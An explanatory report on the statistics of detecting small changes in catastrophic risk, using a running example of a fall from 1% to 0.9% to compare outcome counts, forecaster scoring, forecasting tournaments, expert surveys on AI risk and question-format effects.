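# Detecting small shifts in catastrophic risk with noisy forecasts and intermediate metrics

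## What a small shift in catastrophic risk is and why it is hard to see

Catastrophic risk is the probability of an event that does harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a failure of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that kills a substantial share of humanity. Governments, companies and charities try to lower this risk by passing laws, funding research, stockpiling vaccines and testing AI systems before release. Each measure probably changes the risk very little, often by less than a percentage point. Even so small a change can save many lives. An event that kills a tenth of the world's people kills about 800 million, so lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The methods for detecting such a change come from medical statistics, forecasting research and AI testing, and were developed mostly for events that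 happen often.

### One world, two probabilities

Write C for a given catastrophe within a given period. The marginal risk effect of an intervention is the difference

Δ = P(C with the intervention) − P(C without it),

where everything else goes as it would have gone in each case. A negative Δ means that the intervention helps. The running example is an intervention that lowers the chance of a given catastrophe within ten years from 1% to 0.9%, so that Δ is −0.1 percentage points. The figures are hypothetical, and they stay fixed so that different kinds of evidence can face the same task.

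Δ measures only the effect of the intervention on the probability of C. Neither term in the formula is the probability of C given that we learn somebody has intervened. Governments tend to act when they are already alarmed, so catastrophes might well follow interventions more often than they follow inaction, even if every intervention reduced the risk.

Nobody can observe such a difference directly, for a reason that Holland (1986) made precise in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. He defines the effect of a treatment on a unit u as Yt(u) − Yc(u), where Yt(u) is the outcome the unit would show with the treatment and Yc(u) is the outcome it would show without it. Since the unit either gets the treatment or does not, we can observe only one of the two outcomes. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one.

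Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that the unit would have stayed the same without the treatment. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. The second is to compare averages over many units, some with the treatment and some without. For a global catastrophe, the only unit is the world, so we can't compare averages, at least in this simple form. Assuming constancy is also hard to justify for AI, because the systems, their users and the laws that govern them all change within months.

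We can picture 1,000 worlds, each consistent with everything anyone now knows. The intervention in the running example reduces the number in which the catastrophe occurs from ten to nine. In the simplest case, it prevents the catastrophe in one world and makes no difference in the other 999, but it could also prevent the catastrophe in three worlds and cause it in two, for the same Δ. An observer in one of these worlds sees only one outcome, most likely a decade without the catastrophe, which occurs in 991 of the worlds with the intervention and 990 without it.

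### Points, basis points and shares

The same change can look large or negligible depending on the unit. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes two meanings of reducing a risk by f. A relative reduction takes a risk r to (1 − f)r, so 20% off a risk of 10% leaves 8%. An absolute reduction takes it to r − f, so 20 percentage points off a risk of 30% leaves 10%. In the running example, the absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the relative reduction is 10%. The chance of getting through the decade rises from 99% to 99.1%.

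People respond differently to these equivalent descriptions. Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, asked Swedish general practitioners whether they would take a heart medicine themselves. When told it would cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said yes. When told it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% did. The first wording gave no baseline, and a relative figure without one does not show how large the benefit is.

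The same relative reduction in risk can mean very different absolute reductions. Thorstad examines a model of biological risk by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which assumes that $250 billion of spending would reduce the risk by 1% in relative terms. The model's estimates of the expected number of biological catastrophes per century range from 0.02 down to 1.6 in a million. A 1% reduction is therefore about two basis points per century under the highest estimate, and more than ten thousand times smaller under the lowest.

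A risk also has to be stated over a period of time. If a risk r recurs in each of N periods, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Spread evenly, a 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year, and the running example lowers that annual risk by roughly one basis point. If the 1% risk recurred every decade for a century, the total would be 9.6%. An intervention that worked in all ten decades would lower the total to 8.6%, and one that worked only in the first decade would lower it to 9.5%. Thorstad argues that people alive now have much more control over near periods than distant ones, which is a reason to state effects over a decade and be suspicious of those stated over centuries.

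### Error, power and the weight of evidence

An estimate of Δ can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error would change if someone repeated the work with another sample of patients or another panel of forecasters, and it averages out as the data grow. Bias shifts every repetition in the same direction, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it.

Some bias cancels when one probability is subtracted from another. In the running example, a panel that adds two points to every estimate gives 3% and 2.9%, so it gets Δ exactly right. A panel that triples every estimate gives 3% and 2.7%, which also triples Δ. The worst case is a panel that lowers its estimate by a tenth of a point whenever somebody acts, because it will report the running example's effect even for an intervention that does nothing.

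To account for random error, statisticians usually test whether an estimate is further from zero than chance would readily produce. An estimate that passes is called statistically significant. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run field experiments on poverty, describes the conventions. When there is no effect, the test should find one (a false positive) no more than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real, and the customary target is 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a study of a given size would detect with that power. A smaller effect may be real and still not produce a statistically significant estimate.

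van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, express power through one number, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the true effect divided by the standard deviation of the error in its estimate (the standard error). For 80% power the ratio has to be 2.8: 1.96 to reach the threshold of significance, and 0.84 more so that four estimates in five clear it. To detect the running example with that power, then, an estimate of Δ needs a standard error of about 0.036 percentage points, and it takes a very large number of cases to get there. Medicine, with real patients to count, mostly falls short of the standard for its own effects. Across 45,955 studies in the Cochrane database, a large collection of reviews of medical treatments, van Zwet and Goodman put the median power against the true effect at about 15%.

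Low power hides real effects and also makes statistically significant estimates misleading. Suppose that an estimate of Δ has a standard error of one percentage point, which gives the running example a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1. The power is then 5.1%, barely above the 5% rate at which an intervention with no effect would pass the test. Any estimate that passed would have to be at least 1.96 percentage points in size, which is nearly twenty times the true effect and more than the entire 1% baseline risk. Almost two in five of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign.

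Similar distortions appear in less extreme settings. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites Andrew Gelman and John Carlin's simulation of a study with 6% power, in which significant results overstated the effect 9.7-fold and 24% of them had the wrong sign. For actual randomised trials, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, expect a barely significant result to overstate the effect by a factor of 1.7.

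A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another, and the observation should multiply the odds by that factor. In a worked example from *Too True to be Bad*, a sceptic gives a treatment a 4% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 24. A study with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate then finds a significant effect. That result is 16 times as probable if the treatment works as if it doesn't (0.80 divided by 0.05), so the odds become 16 to 24, and the sceptic should still think it more likely that the treatment does nothing. With the 5.1% power of the previous case, the likelihood ratio would be 1.02.

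Ten years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence that an intervention worked. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that the intervention had the effect in the running example and that it had none. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.991 if it had the effect and 0.990 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.001, so belief that the intervention worked should rise from 50% to about 50.03%. Even a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the intervention, because the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 and belief should drop only to 47%.

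### The size of present forecasts

The 1% in the running example is close to what informed people now say about AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panellists estimated the probability of a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world of slow progress, in which AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a world of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The first two rows below are the median expert's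 forecasts, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |
| Gap as a multiple of the running example's 0.1 points | 9 | 40 | 80 |
| A tenth of the rapid-progress risk, in percentage points | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two rows describe worlds that differ in almost everything to do with AI, so the gap between them is not the marginal effect on risk of anything a single actor could do. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk. The gap is still useful as a rough ceiling. If the whole four-point gap by 2050 were due to the speed of progress, an intervention with a one-in-forty chance of turning the rapid world into the slow one would lower the risk by 0.1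 points, the same as in the running example.

Funders of such work have had effects of this size or smaller in mind. *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed a new grantmaker for projects that could, if all went well, reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) by at least 0.01 percentage points, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points. If that cost stayed constant, a reduction of ten basis points would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The proposal's author later called these numbers off-the-cuff and not at all robust. The author also had no model of how effective any existing project had been, and thought the effects of AI work so far were too unclear to say with confidence whether it had raised or lowered the risk. Both the sign and the size of Δ can therefore be uncertain.

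Forecasts also depend heavily on what counts as C. The same LEAP experts who put the deaths of a tenth of humanity at 1% to 5% by 2050 gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by then. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. As the University of Queensland (2026) summarises it, the survey counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, a much lower bar than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10% likely to reach that bar within five years with no action, and 5 with pragmatic mitigations. This is only loose evidence about the effect of intervening, because the count changes when a risk falls from 10.5%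 to 9.5% but not when one falls from 40% to 11%, and because it covers a whole bundle of measures at once.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about Δ can come from outcomes, forecasts or intermediate metrics. Outcomes are the catastrophes themselves or smaller events of the same kind. Showing that they happen less often with the intervention than without it requires many comparable cases.

When cases are lacking, we can ask people for the two probabilities and subtract. To be useful here, the difference between their answers would have to match the true difference to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and forecasters often disagree by far more than that. A forecaster who answers in whole percentages cannot express the shift in the running example, because 1% and 0.9% both round to 1%.

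An intermediate metric is anything measurable now that may be a step toward the catastrophe or vary with its probability, such as how often an AI system helps with a request for a dangerous pathogen. Researchers can measure a change in such a metric quite precisely by repeating a test thousands of times with and without the intervention. They then need to know how many basis points of catastrophic risk, if any, correspond to that change.

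## How many outcomes or resolved forecasts it would take

The most direct way to measure Δ would be to count catastrophes. If researchers could watch many comparable worlds, they could give half of them the intervention in the running example and compare the two groups after ten years.

Write p0 for the risk without the intervention, p1 for the risk with it, and n for the number of worlds in each group. The frequency of catastrophes in a group has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The estimate of Δ is the difference between two such frequencies, so its variance is the sum of theirs, and its standard error is

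√([p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / n).

Setting p0 − p1 equal to the 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors that 80% power requires, and solving for n, gives

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)².

In the running example, the numerator is 7.84 × 0.018819, or about 0.148, and the denominator is one millionth, so the researchers would need about 148,000 worlds in each group. They should expect about 1,480 catastrophes without the intervention and 1,330 with it. Chance alone gives the difference between the groups a standard deviation of 53, and the expected gap of about 150 is 2.8 times that.

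The same formula gives these figures for other risks:

| Risk without the intervention | Risk with it | Worlds needed per group | Expected catastrophes without the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,560 | 780 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 1,350 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 | 1,480 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.5 million | 1,490 |

When the risk is small, the number of catastrophes needed depends almost entirely on the relative reduction in the risk. To detect a reduction of a tenth, researchers need roughly 1,500 catastrophes in the group without the intervention, and observing that many takes more worlds when catastrophes are rarer. An intervention that halves the risk is far easier to detect, but detecting it still takes thousands of worlds.

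Treating each country as a separate case does not supply enough cases. If half of the world's roughly 200 countries passed a law that cut each country's ten-year risk of a national catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, we would expect one catastrophe over the decade among the countries without the law and 0.9 among those with it. Wars and pandemics also cross borders, so the countries would not be independent cases.

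Games can be replayed enough times to detect a small change in the probability of an outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes work by the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it as many times as they need to compare the distribution of outcomes with and without the change. This is a good way to test whether forecasters can estimate small effects, but a policy's effect in Freeciv is not an estimate of its effect in the real world.

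### One history

In the one world we can observe, a safe decade has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001, and a decade with a catastrophe has one of 0.9. A significant result from a trial with 80% power has a likelihood ratio of 16. If decades are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so matching that result would take about 2,750 safe decades in a row. Even if the intervention works, the chance of such a run is about one in 60 billion, because a catastrophe should occur about once in 110 decades. Each catastrophe cancels the evidence from about 104 safe decades. With these setbacks, it would take about 53,000 decades on average to build up evidence as strong as the trial's, assuming the world recovers from every catastrophe and is otherwise the same afterwards.

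A history without catastrophes is better at ruling out large risks than small ones. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

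There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. If the annual risk has been constant, the rule of three puts it below 3.7% with 95% confidence, which still allows a ten-year risk as high as about 31%. Lowering the bound to 1% per decade would take about 300 decades without a nuclear war. Even that record would be compatible with a risk per decade of 1%, 0.9% or zero.

### Cars and flight software

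Engineers have met the same limit when trying to show that a system almost never fails. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Driving that far would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

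The lower end follows from the rule of three. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven, so it takes about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Showing that a fleet is a tenth safer than human drivers, the same relative reduction as in the running example, would take about 70 billion miles at 80% power, or some 3,000 years for the same 100 cars.

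Kalra's solution is to put more cars on the road. A fleet of 10,000 would cover the 270 million miles in six weeks, and Kalra concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. This works for cars because there can be many of them and each crash harms only a few people.

Flight software has to meet a stricter standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that testing can demonstrate a low failure rate only down to a limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems had prompted the earlier paper. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Engineers often put the limit of realistic testing between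 one failure in 10,000 hours and one in 100,000, so the requirement was at least 10,000 times stricter than that limit.

A long run without failures also justifies less optimism than people might think. Someone who considers every failure rate equally likely beforehand, and then watches a system work for t hours without failure, should give it only an even chance of working for another t hours. Anyone more confident must be relying on something besides the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

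### Scoring a forecaster

If outcomes are too few to reveal Δ, they might still reveal whose probabilities to trust. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, as the survey *Forecasting* (2020) recounts. In its simplest form it is (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

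p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when f = p. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The logarithmic score, also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for very small probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens, which no later forecasts can offset, whereas the Brier penalty is finite.

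Now let two forecasters answer the same independent questions, one always with 0.9% and the other with 1%, and suppose that 0.9% is right. Whenever the event does not happen, the 0.9% forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.000019. Whenever it does, that forecaster's score is worse by 0.001981. The average advantage is (0.01 − 0.009)², or one millionth, and its standard deviation from question to question is about 0.00019. For 80% power, the number of resolved questions has to be

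(2.8 × 0.000189 / 0.000001)² ≈ 280,000.

The 0.9% forecaster wins if fewer than 0.95% of the questions resolve as "yes". For 280,000 questions, the break-even point is 2,660 events. If 0.9% is the true rate, the expected number is 2,520, with a standard deviation of about 50. The gap of 140 events is the 2.8 standard deviations needed.

The logarithmic score does no better here, requiring about 290,000 questions, because it too depends only on how many events happen. Testing directly whether the frequency differed from 1%, without using the scores, would require about 75,000. The logarithmic score is useful for catching gross errors. If a forecaster calls these events impossible, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the first 180 questions will incur an infinite penalty. With the Brier score, it would take about 3,500 questions to show with 80% power that 0.9% was the better forecast.

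Work on infectious disease leads to similar numbers. *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hannaoui, 2026) reports simulations in which checking forecasts of the top 5% of outcomes took about 100,000 observations, even when the forecasts were exactly right. The paper also presents a theorem that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can be wrong about the most extreme outcomes and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of a perfect forecast.

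### What the track records show

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much more even odds. According to *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, the tournaments run for the US intelligence community used questions that experts thought 10% to 90% likely to resolve as "yes". On more than 400 of these over four years, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. Tetlock and his co-authors see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but they say nobody knew where the decline begins because nobody had tested it.

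The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity over the short and long run. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster can score well on such questions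 by expecting nothing to happen, whether or not the small probabilities are right.

The questions on AI progress were more informative. Across three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but all four reflect AI improving faster than most people expected. If they count as one observation, the ratio is between 2 and 4. The 280,000 questions in the calculation above would also have to be independent, and real questions about global risk seldom are.

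Forecasters with similar short-range records can make extremely different long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the annual extinction risk from advanced biotechnology, and the estimate from experts' forecasts was 140 times the estimate from superforecasters'. Results on the 38 resolved questions give no reason to prefer either estimate. Across participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, for every risk the Forecasting Research Institute examined.

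AI forecasters have likely matched superforecasters on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. For the best system, from Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. A high p-value does not prove equality, because a study with little power will seldom find a difference. The institute warned that the confidence intervals were wide and that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little.

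Half the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the platform's price before they answer. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous forum author Dominus compared 527 entries with the platform prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored barely better than always answering 50% until they saw the price, and even then they would have scored better by copying it.

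Even a clear win on this benchmark would not show that a forecaster can tell 0.9% from 1%. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on 57 resolved questions. The confidence interval that Dominus gives implies a standard error of about 0.009, more than 8,000 times the one-millionth gap in Brier score between the two forecasters in the running example.

More recent results also point to near-equality between people and machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier. AI systems can answer hundreds of thousands of questions cheaply, but this doesn't make the questions resolve any sooner, and resolved questions are the scarce resource.

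A good short-range record still shows that a forecaster looks up base rates, updates on news and rarely makes large errors, and these habits probably help with rare events too. But it provides only a rough check on small probabilities. If someone had made 1,000 independent forecasts of 1% and ten of the events had happened, the true frequency could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Distant events pose a separate problem, because a forecaster who does well on next year's elections may rely on trends that will not last until 2050. Alexander notes that human and AI forecasters who do well on other topics have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI did solve one.

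### Predicting other forecasters

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 against the outcome for decades, so some researchers measure intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a forecaster predicts what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing proven forecasters into two teams and rewarding each person for forecasting close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

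In their example of what can go wrong, three people predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. To rule out the low-effort answers, the authors assume that at least one person is known to work hard and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for extinction risk, where superforecasters and experts remained far apart after months of debate.

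An experiment with 1,284 online participants tested the method on questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Some participants could win a bonus for coming close to the outcome, some for coming close to superforecasters' forecasts, and some in a random draw. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for those rewarded on outcomes, −0.52 for those rewarded on superforecasters' forecasts and −0.34 for those in the random draw. The first two did not differ significantly. On a second measure, which used each participant's whole range of forecasts, rewarding people on outcomes worked better than rewarding them on superforecasters' forecasts (p = 0.03).

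*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than people like themselves, which weakens this test. They may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, and so simply tried to find the truth. If so, the result shows that a trusted panel can stand in for an outcome when the panel is known to be good at that type of question, but no panel has such a record for catastrophic risk.

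The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because better forecasters see less risk, but it may also be because people tend to assume others think as they do. If most of a group gives low estimates, a minority gives very high ones, and everyone guesses that others share their view, the majority will predict the group's views better, whichever side is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such measures "imperfect proxies" and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict events that do resolve.

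Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect an error that everyone shares. In the model that Karger and colleagues use to justify the method, each forecaster receives an independent, unbiased signal of the truth. If the signals were all too high by the same amount, every forecast would rise by that amount, so the distances between forecasts and the scores would stay the same. If everyone on two teams forecast a 1% risk both with and without the intervention, both teams would get perfect scores, even if the intervention had lowered the risk to 0.9%.

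## Where the noise in catastrophic risk forecasts comes from

Forecasters of small probabilities tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a number of percentage points. This is because a risk cannot fall below zero, and because people often reach a small probability by multiplying several guesses, which multiplies the errors too. Taking natural logarithms turns multiplied errors into added ones. On that scale, a factor of two is 0.69 log units, a factor of ten is 2.3, and the running example, a fall from 1% to 0.9%, is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. Detecting that fall with 80% power requires an estimate of the change with a standard error of at most 0.105/2.8, or about 0.038 log units.

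### Disagreement and inconsistency

The most visible noise is disagreement between people. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, reports AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within about five years, which ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Groups can also be far apart. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the "concerned" and "skeptical" participants differed by 5.1 log units, nearly 50 times the running example's signal.

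Part of this disagreement comes from forecasters' general tendencies to give high or low estimates, whatever the catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Some may think the world is generally fragile, and others may be more willing to give small probabilities. Either tendency would move a person's estimates with and without an intervention in the same direction.

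*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the variation in the panel's (LEAP's) forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. Experts gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for quantities such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, and the researchers pooled the experts' distributions into one. The variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Across all the questions in this format, uncertainty within forecasters accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%, so getting every expert to agree on the average view would remove only about half of the variation.

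The 49% figure describes how unsure people say they are about quantities, and it does not apply directly to catastrophes. When forecasters predict whether an event will happen, the single probability each one gives already expresses their uncertainty, so the forecasts show only how much they disagree with each other. For example, when asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

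A person can be sure of an answer today and give a different one next week, so inconsistency is different from uncertainty. Human judgments are noisy even in identical cases, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed afterward having given uncharacteristically low probabilities of transformative AI in two conversations with people who might be put off by high ones. The commenter considers some fluctuation natural but sees a consistent trend in one direction as a sign of bias.

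Even modest inconsistency in a forecaster's answers would hide the shift in the running example. If someone's answers to the same question vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 log units, or roughly 20%, the difference between two answers on different days has a standard deviation of 0.28 log units, nearly three times the shift.

Forecasters' views also drift for reasons other than error. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director says that the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% during a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, and that the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. Persuasion or the news at the time might explain these falls. Even the smaller shift, the superforecasters',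 was about 0.27 log units, more than twice the size of the effect in the running example. Anyone who surveyed the superforecasters before and after a new law during those four months could have mistaken this ordinary drift for the law's effect.

### The form of the question

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

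The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They showed people about ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction by 2100 had fallen by a factor of 750,000, or 13.5 log units, which is almost 130 times the running example's signal. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the earlier and new medians for extinction by 2100 must be wrong by a factor of 866 or more, because both would be wrong by that factor if the true probability were midway between them on a log scale.

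People were probably anchoring on the numbers in front of them, but this could have happened in both formats. As titotal points out, everyday percentages mostly lie between 1% and 100%, so asking for a percentage may pull answers up, just as odds and examples of rare events pull them down. The researchers changed the examples and the units together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. When they removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such people may be badly miscalibrated, or may just mean that the risk is very low.

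An answer can be repeatable without being accurate. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate survey of 395 people in the United States, also found a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years.

Changing the format changes the apparent value of an intervention even if everyone agrees on its relative effect. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth removes half a percentage point if the risk is 5%, but only 1 in 150 million if the risk is 1 in 15 million. Averaging the estimates from the two formats doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends heavily on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000.

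An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that specialists should be harder to sway because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. This is plausible, but another commenter objected that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller among specialists and still be large. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude, their 0.38% for extinction from AI would become 0.00038%.

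When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, and no published test appears to have followed. Pavel Atanasov was then leading a large experiment on low-probability forecasts, with a few hundred participants so far, and early results suggested that some formats produced more accurate answers than others. An experiment like this can use questions with known answers. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez revised this to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped here as a reference point, but it is harder to say whether reference points would help with extinction, because nobody knows where they ought to lie.

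Question format also affects AI researchers' forecasts on other topics. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the year by which they thought this would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, but the 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations", although respondents may have taken the two words to mean different things.

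*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found framing effects on all its prediction questions, and averaged the two versions. Grace and colleagues did the same, and said they did not know whether either version was more accurate. These results concern dates rather than risks. A factor of two is tiny compared with a factor of 750,000, but it is still a much larger change than a 10% fall.

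### Round numbers

When one person's belief falls from exactly 1% to 0.9%, as in the running example, rounding to the nearest whole percentage hides the change, but a group's average can still show it. Suppose people's beliefs are spread evenly over several percentage points, and everyone lowers their belief by 0.1 points and rounds to the nearest whole percentage. Someone who goes from 1.55% to 1.45% will report a drop from 2% to 1%. One person in ten crosses a boundary like this, so the average answer falls by 0.1 points, the same as the true change. The individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so about 70 people would be enough to detect the average change with 80% power.

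People favour round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. If they think in those numbers as well as report them, few will change their forecasts when the risk shifts slightly. Surveys of catastrophic risk also tend to report medians, and the median may stay at 1% even when a tenth of the group has changed its forecasts.

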